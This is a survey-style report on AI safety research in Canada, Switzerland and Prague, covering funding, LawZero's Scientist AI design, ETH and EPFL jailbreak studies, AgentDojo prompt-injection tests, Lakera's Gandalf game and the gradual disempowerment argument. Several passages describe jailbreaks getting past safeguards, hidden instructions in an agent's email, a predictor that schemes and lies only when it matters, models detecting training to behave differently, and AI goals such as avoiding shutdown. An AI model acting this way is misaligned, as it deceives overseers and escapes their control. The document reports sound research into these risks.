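| Awards by CIFAR | Projects | Amount for each |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst grants, June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 over two years |
| Alignment Project grants, February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second |

The first two rows add up to C$2.4 million, about a tenth of CIFAR's money. A Catalyst grant supports up to two postdoctoral researchers. CIFAR has since added eight projects on social questions, including Indigenous control of data and the certification of AI for professional work.

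Only about four of the first ten projects count as AI safety in the narrow sense. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists one by Bengio, who is trying to find the hidden reasons behind a model's answers and hopes to use this work to monitor AI agents. Gauthier Gidel, also at Mila, is automating the search for inputs that make a model break its rules. In Toronto, Sheila McIlraith is working on ways to turn written instructions, such as a training manual, into formal rules for an AI agent. Hadfield's project uses debates between AI agents to improve their reasoning about social norms. The other six cover subjects such as disinformation, privacy, and safety in automated chemistry laboratories.

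This breadth was deliberate. The programme's directors told Lowey (2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*) that they would begin with known and emerging risks and leave the possible threat to human survival until later. The two larger networks follow the same approach. One works on fake evidence in courts, and the other on AI systems that handle some dialects worse than others (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*).

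The four grants from 2026, funded by Canada's C$1 million contribution to the British-led Alignment Project, are closer to the work of the specialist organisations in Berkeley and London. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes two projects in Toronto and two in Edmonton. In Toronto, Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for guarantees about how groups of AI agents will behave, and the physicist Yonatan Kahn is making artificial data with known properties to test theories of how models learn. In Edmonton, Linglong Kong is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has begun to misbehave. Bei Jiang is adapting statistical methods for rare events to failures that ordinary testing would probably never find, such as a model giving dangerous help once in ten million conversations, which could still happen many times a day.

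The institute has far less money than its British counterpart. Its original budget comes to C$10 million a year, while the AI Security Institute's £66 million is worth about C$120 million. Professors who stay at their universities do most of its published research, whereas the British institute employs a large technical staff. The national AI strategy of June 2026 promised the Canadian institute C$50 million, according to Narcity's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*. In December the government added C$2 million for research on defending against cyberattacks, days after an apparent attack on a federal export-control system, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

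### LawZero

Bengio began work on what became LawZero inside Mila in the spring of 2024 and launched it as a separate nonprofit in June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that it had 15 staff and US$30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months. Its backers include the Gates Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving, so it shares some donors with the nonprofits in Berkeley. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, thought it could reach 100 within a year.

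In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing centre in Canada. Canada's share is more than five times what CIFAR received for its whole safety programme, but less than a tenth of the C$1.6 billion the government may invest in Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses.

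LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from "market and government pressures", as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports. The Canadian and German governments will now supply most of its known funding, and ministers in both countries have presented the project as a way to depend less on foreign technology. The two governments may therefore want a useful national AI system before LawZero can show that its design is safe.

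### How Scientist AI is meant to work

A chatbot first learns to imitate human writing and then to give answers people approve of. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that both stages can give a system goals nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and predict events without trying to change anything. It could suggest hypotheses to human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and help researchers build more capable systems safely. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worked out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety.

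The design begins with the training data, in which software rewrites most sentences as records of what somebody said. If a blogger writes that a bridge is unsafe, the software records that the blogger made this claim on that date, and leaves open whether the bridge is unsafe. It records only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as plain facts.

The system then learns to explain the records. The possible explanations for the blogger's claim must always include that the bridge really is unsafe, though the blogger might also be mistaken or lying. If engineers, drivers and a local newspaper all report cracks, a real fault explains all their statements. Bengio and his colleagues expect this approach to favor finding facts over imitating speakers. Users could then ask whether the bridge is unsafe, rather than what a person would say about it.

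Every answer the network gives is a probability. In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a probability for each possible explanation, called the prior, and updates it using the data to get the posterior. The target is P(y | x, D), the probability that statement y is true given the context x and the dataset D. The prior favours simpler explanations. Training brings the network's estimate, Q(y | x), as close to the target as the available computing power allows, but the posterior can itself be wrong if the data are poor.

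Training must also ignore the effects of the system's own predictions, a condition called consequence invariance. If developers rewarded a system whenever its forecasts came true, it might learn to predict bank runs, because a public warning can make customers withdraw their money. A Scientist AI would instead learn from a dataset fixed in advance. Its developers could not choose between two versions by comparing the accuracy of their predictions after release, and they could add later events to the data only when training a new system. The predictor may still forecast what its answer would cause, but its training does not reward it for causing one outcome over another.

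For harder questions, a second component generates intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof. The predictor gives each step a probability and combines them into an answer, so people can inspect the reasoning. Ordinary computer code then checks each proposed answer or action before release. It uses the predictor to estimate how much the proposal would raise the odds of particular harms compared with doing nothing, and blocks it if the increase is above a set limit. The same check could screen the actions of another company's AI agent.

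The safety argument concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make serious harm too likely even with this check in place. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible ones with a similar training error. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his colleagues expect R to be tiny because a major disaster would require many false safety judgments that fit together. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for making anything happen.

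### The main objection

Removing rewards for outcomes may not be enough to prevent a network from developing goals. A network that predicts people well has to represent planning and deception, and training might produce an internal process that uses these abilities for a goal of its own. Such a process could answer honestly nearly all the time and lie only when it mattered.

Bengio replies that a scheming predictor would have to distort many safety judgments in a consistent way. Either those distortions would make its predictions less accurate, which training penalises, or the scheming would show up in its written explanations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* concedes that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, so inspecting explanations would not catch everything.

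The dispute therefore depends on whether C and R are small. The theorem does not prove that they are, and the paper gives reasons to expect it but no measurements from a trained network. The argument also excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and any disaster that a single wrong judgment could cause. These are large exclusions for a system whose most likely first use is to approve or block the actions of other AI systems.

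A more practical objection is that customers want AI that does things. Bengio accepts that most leading companies will keep building agents because they expect quick profits, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). He answers that an honest predictor could supervise those agents and serve as a foundation for more complex systems, though he thinks good governance will also be necessary. But the safety argument for the predictor doesn't cover agents built on top of it. LawZero is now researching such agents, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and they will need their own safety argument.

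LawZero's main results so far are theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what the software for rewriting the training data must achieve, but gives no finished method. LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models. In one, researchers disturbed a model's internal activations while it processed one sentence of a text, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes cause similar disturbances during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained and behave differently. The experiment does not test whether a Scientist AI would work.

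LawZero has not settled on a product. It first aims to build a safety check that companies could add to their existing models, but its managers have also considered building an alternative to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Canada beside the United States and Britain

Canada accounts for 3% of the articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad count of AI safety research. That is roughly 35 articles per million people, about the same as in the United States and Britain. About 14% of Canada's articles are highly cited, equal to the American rate and slightly above Britain's 13%. No Canadian university is in the world's top ten for the number of safety articles, so the work is probably spread over several institutions.

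The organisation count gives a very different result. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only one Canadian organisation, LawZero, with 10 full-time equivalents. Adding Krueger's group of 15 and using LawZero's 2026 staff of 40 would raise the total to 55, although some of the 40 are not researchers. That is far below the British figure of 143 but more than three times the total for Zurich, Prague and Israel.

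On these figures Canada ranks third among the national hubs, a long way behind Britain. Its professors have had a large influence on the field, but outside the universities it has far fewer employers than Berkeley or London. When MIRI considered moving to the Toronto area in 2020, the area had plenty of AI researchers but few specialist safety organisations. LawZero's growth is changing this in Montreal, but nearly three quarters of the people in the revised Canadian total work there, and the organisation is only a year and a half old and has yet to show that its central idea works in practice.

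## Switzerland

Switzerland trains and employs many machine learning researchers, but it has hardly any organisations focused mainly on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists one Swiss organisation, the security company Lakera, with three full-time-equivalent technical staff. It omits Swiss university groups, which produce most of the country's published safety research. The American university groups it lists outside the Bay Area have about six people each, so adding one Zurich group of that size would triple the Swiss figure.

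Swiss safety research is mainly about security and robustness. Anthropic and OpenAI have opened offices in Zurich to develop models, but little of the work there is safety research.

### Where the talent comes from

ETH Zurich is one of Europe's leading technical universities. Switzerland's other federal technical university, EPFL, is in Lausanne. Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper NZZ, credits the two universities with giving Switzerland the world's highest density of highly trained AI experts. Google's Zurich office, its largest research centre outside the United States, employs more than 5,000 people, according to a brochure from the regional investment agency, Greater Zurich Area (2026). IBM has had a laboratory nearby since 1956, and Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia also do research in the area.

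Michael Siegenthaler, a labour economist at ETH's KOF institute, says the city's attractions also include quality of life, political stability and fairly low taxes. In Tio's *Stipendi fino a 680mila franchi*, he adds that companies such as Google draw in further investment and specialists. The drawback is growing competition for skilled staff and housing.

The companies build ties with students before they graduate. In 2026 Google gave 500,000 francs to the ETH AI Center, the university's main AI research hub, and Google has also provided money and mentors for three doctoral researchers. Andreas Krause, who heads the centre, told NZZ that a large share of its graduates go to big technology companies. Of the 12 former doctoral students whose careers the newspaper could trace, seven had joined American technology companies, according to Blick's *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic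 in Zürich*. Twelve people are too few for a reliable percentage, and some graduates who join American companies stay in Zurich.

An older Swiss link to AI safety is in Lugano, where the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA) has worked on neural networks and reinforcement learning since long before either was popular. Shane Legg of DeepMind wrote his doctoral thesis at IDSIA under Marcus Hutter and received his degree from the University of Lugano. The Greater Zurich Area brochure calls IDSIA "the birthplace of DeepMind", which is an exaggeration.

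Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence precisely enough to apply to any machine. They described it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment it might face. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that could simulate the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate.

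Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program, but the definition is useful for reasoning about ideal agents. Hutter had already described the agent that would score highest, which he called AIXI, and researchers in agent foundations later used it to study how a very capable agent might go wrong. An agent can score well even if it is rewarded for things that people would not want.

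### Security and robustness at the universities

Martin Vechev's group at ETH tries to prove that a neural network will behave correctly. A change too small for a person to see can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Testing thousands of altered pictures cannot rule this out, because far more alterations are possible. In *AI2* (2018), Vechev and colleagues instead treated all the permitted alterations of a picture as one geometric shape and calculated how each layer of the network would transform it. If every point in the final shape has the right label, no permitted alteration can fool the network.

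The calculation has to simplify the shape, which adds some points that no real picture could produce, so a wrong label in the final shape may be a false alarm. The method also becomes slow and imprecise for large networks, so it can't yet certify a modern chatbot. It covers only the kinds of alteration that its users specify in advance.

Florian Tramèr's group, also at ETH, mostly works from the attacker's side, looking for ways to break AI systems or extract private data from them and testing whether proposed defences work. One of its papers, *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Kristina Nikolić, Tramèr and two colleagues, examines whether a model's answers are any good after somebody gets past its safety rules. Most studies of jailbreaks count how often the model answers a forbidden question.

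This is hard to test on truly dangerous questions, since few people can judge the answers and nobody should try them out. The researchers got round the problem by making models refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, for which they already had the correct answers. They then applied eight known types of jailbreak and marked the models' answers on five sets of questions. The "tax" is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

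jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

A model that normally gets 90% of questions right and gets 45% right after a jailbreak has a jailbreak tax of 50%. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals on mathematics, but the worst of them cut accuracy by 92%. Jailbreaks with similar success rates had very different taxes, so the success rate does not indicate how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

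An artificial refusal to do arithmetic may differ from a commercial model's refusal to help with a weapon, so the researchers also rewrote school mathematics problems to mention dangerous subjects, which made a commercial model refuse them without special training. The jailbreaks reduced accuracy here too. Most of the evidence, however, comes from problems that require several steps of reasoning, and a model might lose less accuracy when it only has to recall a fact. Some of the attacks also reduced accuracy only slightly, and a determined attacker could choose those.

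The paper is relevant to how governments interpret their tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has tested. But counting broken safeguards may overstate how much help a criminal would get, and understate the danger from a rarer attack that leaves the model's abilities intact.

Tramèr's group has also supplied tools for this testing. AgentDojo, published in 2024, measures whether an AI agent obeys instructions that an outsider has hidden in its data, such as in an email it reads for its user. It contains 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing a calendar or making a bank payment, and 629 security tests. The American government's testing centre used AgentDojo to test an Anthropic model in early 2025. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and a new one the testers developed succeeded in 81%. A defence that does well against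 existing attacks may therefore still be quite weak against new ones.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion of EPFL got past the safeguards of every leading chatbot they tested by adapting their method to each one.

Swiss universities also have their own language model to study. More than 70 professors take part in the Swiss AI Initiative, which uses Alps, a national supercomputer. In 2025 ETH, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose parameters, training data and code are public. Researchers can trace its behaviour back to its training, which they can't do with a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI. But Apertus is much less capable than those models, so it is poorly suited to research on the most dangerous abilities.

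In the Emerging Technology Observatory's count, no Swiss university is in the world's top ten for safety articles or for highly cited safety articles. The Swiss groups are influential for their size because other researchers use their tests, and because security research often needs less computing power than training a large model.

### Two companies and a nonprofit

Lakera sells software that checks the inputs and outputs of a company's AI systems and blocks attempts to manipulate them. It is best known for Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, with stronger defences at each level. The game publicises Lakera and gives it a large, steady supply of attacks from people who adapt when an attempt fails.

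Lakera's researchers used the game for *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which came with a public collection of 279,000 attacks. They also studied how defences affect ordinary users, and found that telling a model to guard a secret could make its answers to innocent questions worse, even when it did not refuse them. A test that counts only blocked attacks and wrongful refusals would miss this decline in quality. Several layers of defence worked better than one, and a system with a narrow purpose was easier to protect than a general assistant.

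When Check Point agreed to buy Lakera in September 2025, it said it would build its AI security centre around the company. The sale gives Lakera's methods a much larger market, but Check Point's customers mostly want protection from hackers and data leaks, which are only part of what AI safety researchers worry about.

LatticeFlow grew out of the robustness research at ETH. Petar Tsankov, one of Vechev's co-authors on *AI2*, founded it in 2020 with Vechev and other ETH researchers. The company sells tools for finding faults in AI systems and assessing whether they meet legal and technical standards. In October 2024 LatticeFlow, ETH and INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, released COMPL-AI, which turns the European Union's AI Act into tests for language models. The Act, for instance, requires certain systems to be robust but doesn't define how to measure this. The COMPL-AI team derived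 18 technical requirements from the law and matched them to 27 tests.

They ran the tests on 12 models and found the greatest weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found that some requirements had no good test, so a high score doesn't prove that a model complies with the law. LatticeFlow isn't on McAleese's list, although its work fits a broad definition of safety at least as well as Lakera's does.

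EuroSafeAI comes closer to the narrow definition. In *Join Our Mission*, it describes itself as a Swiss nonprofit that assesses and reduces threats from advanced AI, including systems that "may act contrary to developer intent". It works with DeepMind, among others. It is unclear how much of this work happens in Switzerland. Its email address has "Zurich" in it, but its website has a University of Toronto address, and the one job it advertises, for a part-time communications manager, is in Toronto. EuroSafeAI is therefore weak evidence of a nonprofit sector in Zurich like those in Berkeley and London.

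### What Anthropic and OpenAI do in Zurich

Anthropic opened its Zurich office in late 2024 under Neil Houlsby, a researcher from Google DeepMind who had lived in the area for more than ten years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said Houlsby's team would work on "core technical challenges in safe, and responsible ML and AI". The same announcement, published by Greater Zurich Area, lists the office's specific subjects as large language models and the infrastructure for developing them, with a focus on multimodal capabilities (handling images and sound as well as text).

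Nearly all of Anthropic's job advertisements include general statements about safety, so the descriptions of specific jobs give a better idea of the work. The Zurich post advertised in *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* is on a team that mainly gives models the ability to understand and use "modalities other than text". In April 2026 Anthropic's *Join our team* listed four jobs in Zurich. One was in pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, and one was in post-training, which turns the result into a usable assistant. The other two were in detection and response, the team that protects the company from intruders. Anthropic's openings in alignment science were in San Francisco and London.

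The post-training job does include some safety work. According to Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training*, this stage improves a model's alignment and safety along with its capabilities. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) shows that by September the company was also hiring in Zurich for work on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity. An outsider cannot tell how much of either job counts as safety research, but neither is on a team that studies alignment full time.

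The office has about 20 staff, but Anthropic is renting 2,500 square metres in a former post office on the river Limmat, with room for about 150 desks. Tio expects the move in the first half of 2027. Anthropic has not said how many people it will hire. For comparison, its London office had about 200 staff in May 2026 and plans for 800, according to CNA's *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office*.

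In spring 2026 Anthropic advertised Zurich research jobs at 280,000 to 680,000 francs a year. Blick puts the average salary of an AI engineer in Switzerland at about 113,600 francs. A university or a new safety nonprofit can't match Anthropic's pay, so the labs' arrival may make it harder to build independent safety organisations in Zurich, though it also brings more experienced researchers to the city.

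OpenAI announced its Zurich office in December 2024, when it hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from Google DeepMind. The Decoder reported that the office would begin with multimodal research. Like Houlsby, the three had helped develop the Vision Transformer, a neural network that divides a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Google had already gathered these image specialists in Zurich, and its rivals opened offices where they could hire them. This probably explains why both offices focused on multimodal models rather than safety.

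All three of OpenAI's founding researchers left for Meta in June 2025, about half a year after the announcement. Beyer said he would stay in Zurich, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team*. Houlsby has stayed at Anthropic, and Moneycab's *Presse* still described him as head of its Zurich office in late November 2026.

OpenAI's Zurich office has stayed open since they left. In early November 2026 OpenAI had 814 openings worldwide. At least two were only in Zurich, one for an engineer to help customers use its models and one for a researcher on training data. Its alignment openings were all in San Francisco. A few other safety jobs were available in two unnamed places, so Zurich could be one of them. OpenAI's planned research centre in London, by contrast, will include safety work.

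Neither office therefore adds much to Switzerland's safety workforce at present. They could still help indirectly, since people who have trained frontier models have skills that safety teams need. Anthropic is also keeping up its contacts with ETH Zurich, where Kaplan is due to speak on 10 December, according to the university's *Global Lecture Series* (2026).

### Bringing people into the field

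A local group, Zurich AI Safety, has been trying to turn some of this talent towards safety. On 27 September 2025 it held the Zurich AI Safety Day at ETH with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Open Philanthropy paid for the event. *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day* reports that more than 200 of the over 350 applicants attended, along with more than 20 organisations. The programme had 14 talks and workshops, with separate sessions on technical research, governance and careers.

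The idea came from a BlueDot discussion group, and most of the organisers were volunteers with little experience running conferences. They received the grant only a month before the event. Because they had a recognised student group at ETH, they could book rooms before they had any money and use most of them for free.

The organizers called the event an AI safety conference rather than an effective altruism one, hoping to attract people who already worked in AI. They aimed for about 40% newcomers to the field and got 36.5%. They also invited journalists and politicians, but none took part.

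In the feedback survey, participants rated the day 4.63 out of 5 on average, and 80% said they had decided on concrete next steps. Only 85 people replied, about a third of those asked, and the most enthusiastic were probably the most likely to reply. The survey measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many people went on to do safety research, or how many of those stayed in Switzerland.

Engineers who move into AI safety may find it difficult to stay in Switzerland. The organisations at the conference's careers fair included the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which are in London, and FAR.AI and Palisade Research, which are in Berkeley. A conference like this can help an engineer in Zurich enter the field without creating a safety job there, though the organisers also wanted to build up a Swiss and European community.

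The second conference, the Swiss AI Safety Days, was scheduled for 7 and 8 November 2026, again at ETH. The organisers planned for more than 300 participants and 30 organisations, with more staff and more time to prepare than before. Their plan to grow by half in a year suggests that there was more demand than the first event could meet.

Safety remains a small part of Zürich's AI scene. The Zürich AI Festival, a general AI event that the ETH AI Center and Greater Zurich Area organise, drew more than 6,500 people in 2025, according to Assodigitale's *Zürich AI Festival riunisce ricerca e imprese sull'intelligenza affidabile* (2026). Its 2026 theme was "Trusted Intelligence", but most of the programme covered uses of AI in fields such as health, finance and robotics.

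### Geneva and international policy

Geneva's role differs from Zurich's because it hosts the European headquarters of the United Nations and many international bodies. In July 2026 the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance there, with governments, companies, academics and campaign groups. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres warned about the speed of AI development and the small number of companies and countries that control it. Delegates also had the first findings of a UN scientific panel on AI to consider. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

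Switzerland will also host the next global AI summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The series began at Bletchley Park in 2023 as a meeting on AI safety and has since moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, mainly wants to make Switzerland more attractive to AI companies and to make progress on international cooperation, according to Cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). His government favours some regulation, but as little as possible, to avoid holding back innovation.

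The government has set aside about six million francs for the summit and prefers to invite ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of government. Rösti thinks this will lead to more concrete discussions. An October edition of Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* (2026) reports that Swiss politicians from all parties want a larger summit with national leaders and the heads of the big AI companies.

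## Prague

Prague has no frontier lab. Stephen McAleese's 2025 list has two entries for the city, the company GoodAI and the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University, with five technical staff each. The hub grew out of a private company, a volunteer movement and a series of short courses, and it held regular events for several years before it had a dedicated research group.

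### How the hub began

Marek Rosa, who owned a successful video game studio, founded GoodAI in 2014 and put $10 million of his own money into it. Like DeepMind, the company wanted to build general AI, but it had far less money. In 2018 it ran a competition for ideas on how to keep developers from neglecting safety in a race to build such systems. GoodAI gave people in Prague who cared about advanced AI a place to work, but most of the city's later safety research came from people who had met in other ways.

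Many of them belonged to the effective altruism and rationalist communities. Jan Kulveit, a physicist, helped start the Czech effective altruism association. CFAR, the Berkeley organisation that teaches reasoning techniques, was running several workshops a year in Prague by 2020 and had been training a group of Czech instructors, according to *Location Discussion Takeaways*. The post recommends supporting secondary hubs such as Prague, partly because EU citizens can move there much more easily than to the United States.

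The Human-aligned AI Summer School first took place in Prague in August 2018 and has returned several times. Over a few days, researchers from larger hubs teach students and other newcomers to the field. This format suits a small hub, which can bring in teachers briefly even if it could not employ them all year.

Kulveit earned his doctorate at Charles University and then became a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to MATS's *Jan Kulveit*, he also co-founded a project to forecast the Covid-19 pandemic and advised the Czech government and the World Health Organization. In 2022, when the Oxford institute could no longer hire, he and Tomáš Gavenčiak launched ACS in Prague.

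ACS belongs to the university's Center for Theoretical Studies, a small institute whose staff include physicists, evolutionary biologists and anthropologists. Students can write a master's or doctoral thesis with the group. A nonprofit supports the group alongside the university, so ACS can pay more than a Czech academic post would.

Much of ACS's known funding comes from Jaan Tallinn, who also backed Anthropic and the Cambridge risk centre. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to him, lists $425,000 for ACS in 2022, paid through the Prague nonprofit Epistea. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists only $64,000. That is less than the lowest salary ACS advertised a year later, so the group must have had other income.

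The Center for Theoretical Studies' *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists six contributors to the research. One of them, Nora Ammann, has also worked for ARIA, the British research agency.

### An alignment problem at every boundary

When ACS announced itself in 2022, it described its subject as the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals. Such boundaries lie between an AI system and its developers, the developers and their company, the company and the government, and the government and its citizens. Researchers usually work on one boundary and assume that somebody will deal with the rest. For example, they might try to make the first very powerful AI obey its creators and expect it to help sort out politics afterwards.

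ACS thinks there is a good chance this won't work, because solving the problem at one boundary can make it worse at another. Suppose a company builds a system that is extremely good at understanding and persuading people, and the system does exactly what the company wants. The company has solved its own alignment problem, but voters may find it much harder to control their government.

ACS wanted a "vertical game theory", a mathematical theory of how a larger agent and its members influence each other. A company can have goals that none of its employees has, and it can change what its employees want. Game theory mostly describes agents at the same level, such as two rival companies. Voting theory describes how individual preferences add up to a group decision, but not how a group shapes its members, as when a movement turns its followers into cultists.

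Serving a single person raises a similar difficulty. ACS's simple model treats a person as several parts that want different things, share one picture of the world, and combine their wants into a decision by a rule such as a vote. Someone may want both to smoke and to stop. An assistant could serve the want that usually wins or the one the person would endorse after some thought, and it would behave differently in each case. A consistent person might also be easier to serve, which would give the assistant a reason to push its user to become consistent.

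Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objected that this approach groups very different problems together. In his view, building an extremely capable AI that does not kill everyone is far harder than any problem of company management or politics, and requires different skills. If he is right, work on the easier boundaries would do little to solve the problem that matters most.

Kulveit traced the disagreement to a question about how AI will advance. If one system suddenly becomes much more capable than everything else, the boundary between that system and its developers will decide the outcome. If abilities grow more steadily, AI will transform politics and the economy before any single system can overpower the rest of the world, and many institutions will influence what happens. Kulveit accepted that he would be much more pessimistic about his own research if he expected sudden jumps.

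### Losing influence without a takeover

The group's best-known paper applies this way of thinking to society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if nobody misuses AI and no system deceives its developers and seizes control. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve one or the other. Only two of the six authors, Kulveit and Ammann, belonged to ACS. Two others, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, work in Montreal and Toronto. The argument also appeared as a position paper at the ICML conference under the title *Position* (Kulveit et al., 2025).

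At present, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people control them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the larger reason is that these systems cannot run without people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, people lose both kinds of influence.

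In the economy, the process would start with ordinary competition. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. AI may be able to do those other tasks too. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and people would have less reason to train for work they expected AI to do. In the paper's simple model, wages rise for a while and then collapse shortly before automation is complete, so rising wages in the early years would not mean that workers were safe.

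People might still live well on investments or state payments while directing a shrinking share of the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people can't afford even basic goods despite a booming economy.

Culture's safeguard is that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such a belief going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts became training data for later models. Some models from other companies will now take on the same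 personality after a few lines of prompting.

The closest existing parallel for the state is a country that relies on oil revenue. Its government depends less on taxes from its citizens, so it can give them less attention. Profits from AI could put many more governments in that position. Automating the police and army would also remove an old check on rulers, since human officers and soldiers can refuse an order.

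If the state protected people from the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer relied on them. The companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying against the tax and winning over public opinion.

The paper suggests ways to slow the process. Governments could track how many major business decisions AI systems make, require human oversight of critical ones, and tax AI revenue. AI delegates could represent people's interests. But most limits on AI would cost money, so companies and countries would have a reason to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

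### Would owning the AI be enough?

The main objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that people would keep control if AI systems did what their owners wanted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the convincing versions need either misaligned AI or a small group that seizes power. People without jobs could ask AI advisers to invest for them, much as people use fund managers today. They would still own most of the economy and could pay for the culture they liked. Political leaders would see the danger coming and adjust their AI systems. Gradual disempowerment would then be a side effect of two risks that researchers already study.

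Kulveit replied that the argument holds even if AI systems are aligned in the ordinary sense of doing what their developers want and approve of. Ownership can become a formality, just as the British tax authority collects money in the king's name but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Property also depends on a state that enforces the owner's rights. Someone who loses their savings today can earn a wage, but in an automated economy they could not.

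Wealth may not protect people from cultural influence, because culture shapes what they want. Kulveit gives the example of anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, that can influence the opinions of billionaires. He also asked whom a government's AI would obey. Officials might end up approving whatever it proposed if it served the institution, and the country would be close to a dictatorship if it served the president personally.

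The example of the monarchy also supports the other side. English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and the overthrow of another king, which is more like a violent takeover than a slow drift. The reply shows that people can formally own something without controlling it, but not that owners with honest and capable AI advisers would fail to notice they were losing control, or that they could not act together once they noticed. Competition is therefore the strongest part of the case, since an owner may see the danger and still hand over decisions to avoid falling behind.

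A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, an assumption that has held so far.

### How language models judge human writing

Researchers can already test whether AI systems that choose on people's behalf put human work at a disadvantage, which is one small part of the story. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a study in the American journal *PNAS* by three ACS researchers and three collaborators, had language models choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and the other by a language model.

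The study covered 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each seller's description to a plain list of features. A model then wrote an advertisement from that list alone. For the papers, the model read everything except the abstract and wrote a new one of about the same length. For the films, it summarised the plot from memory, given only the title and year. The human summaries came from Wikipedia.

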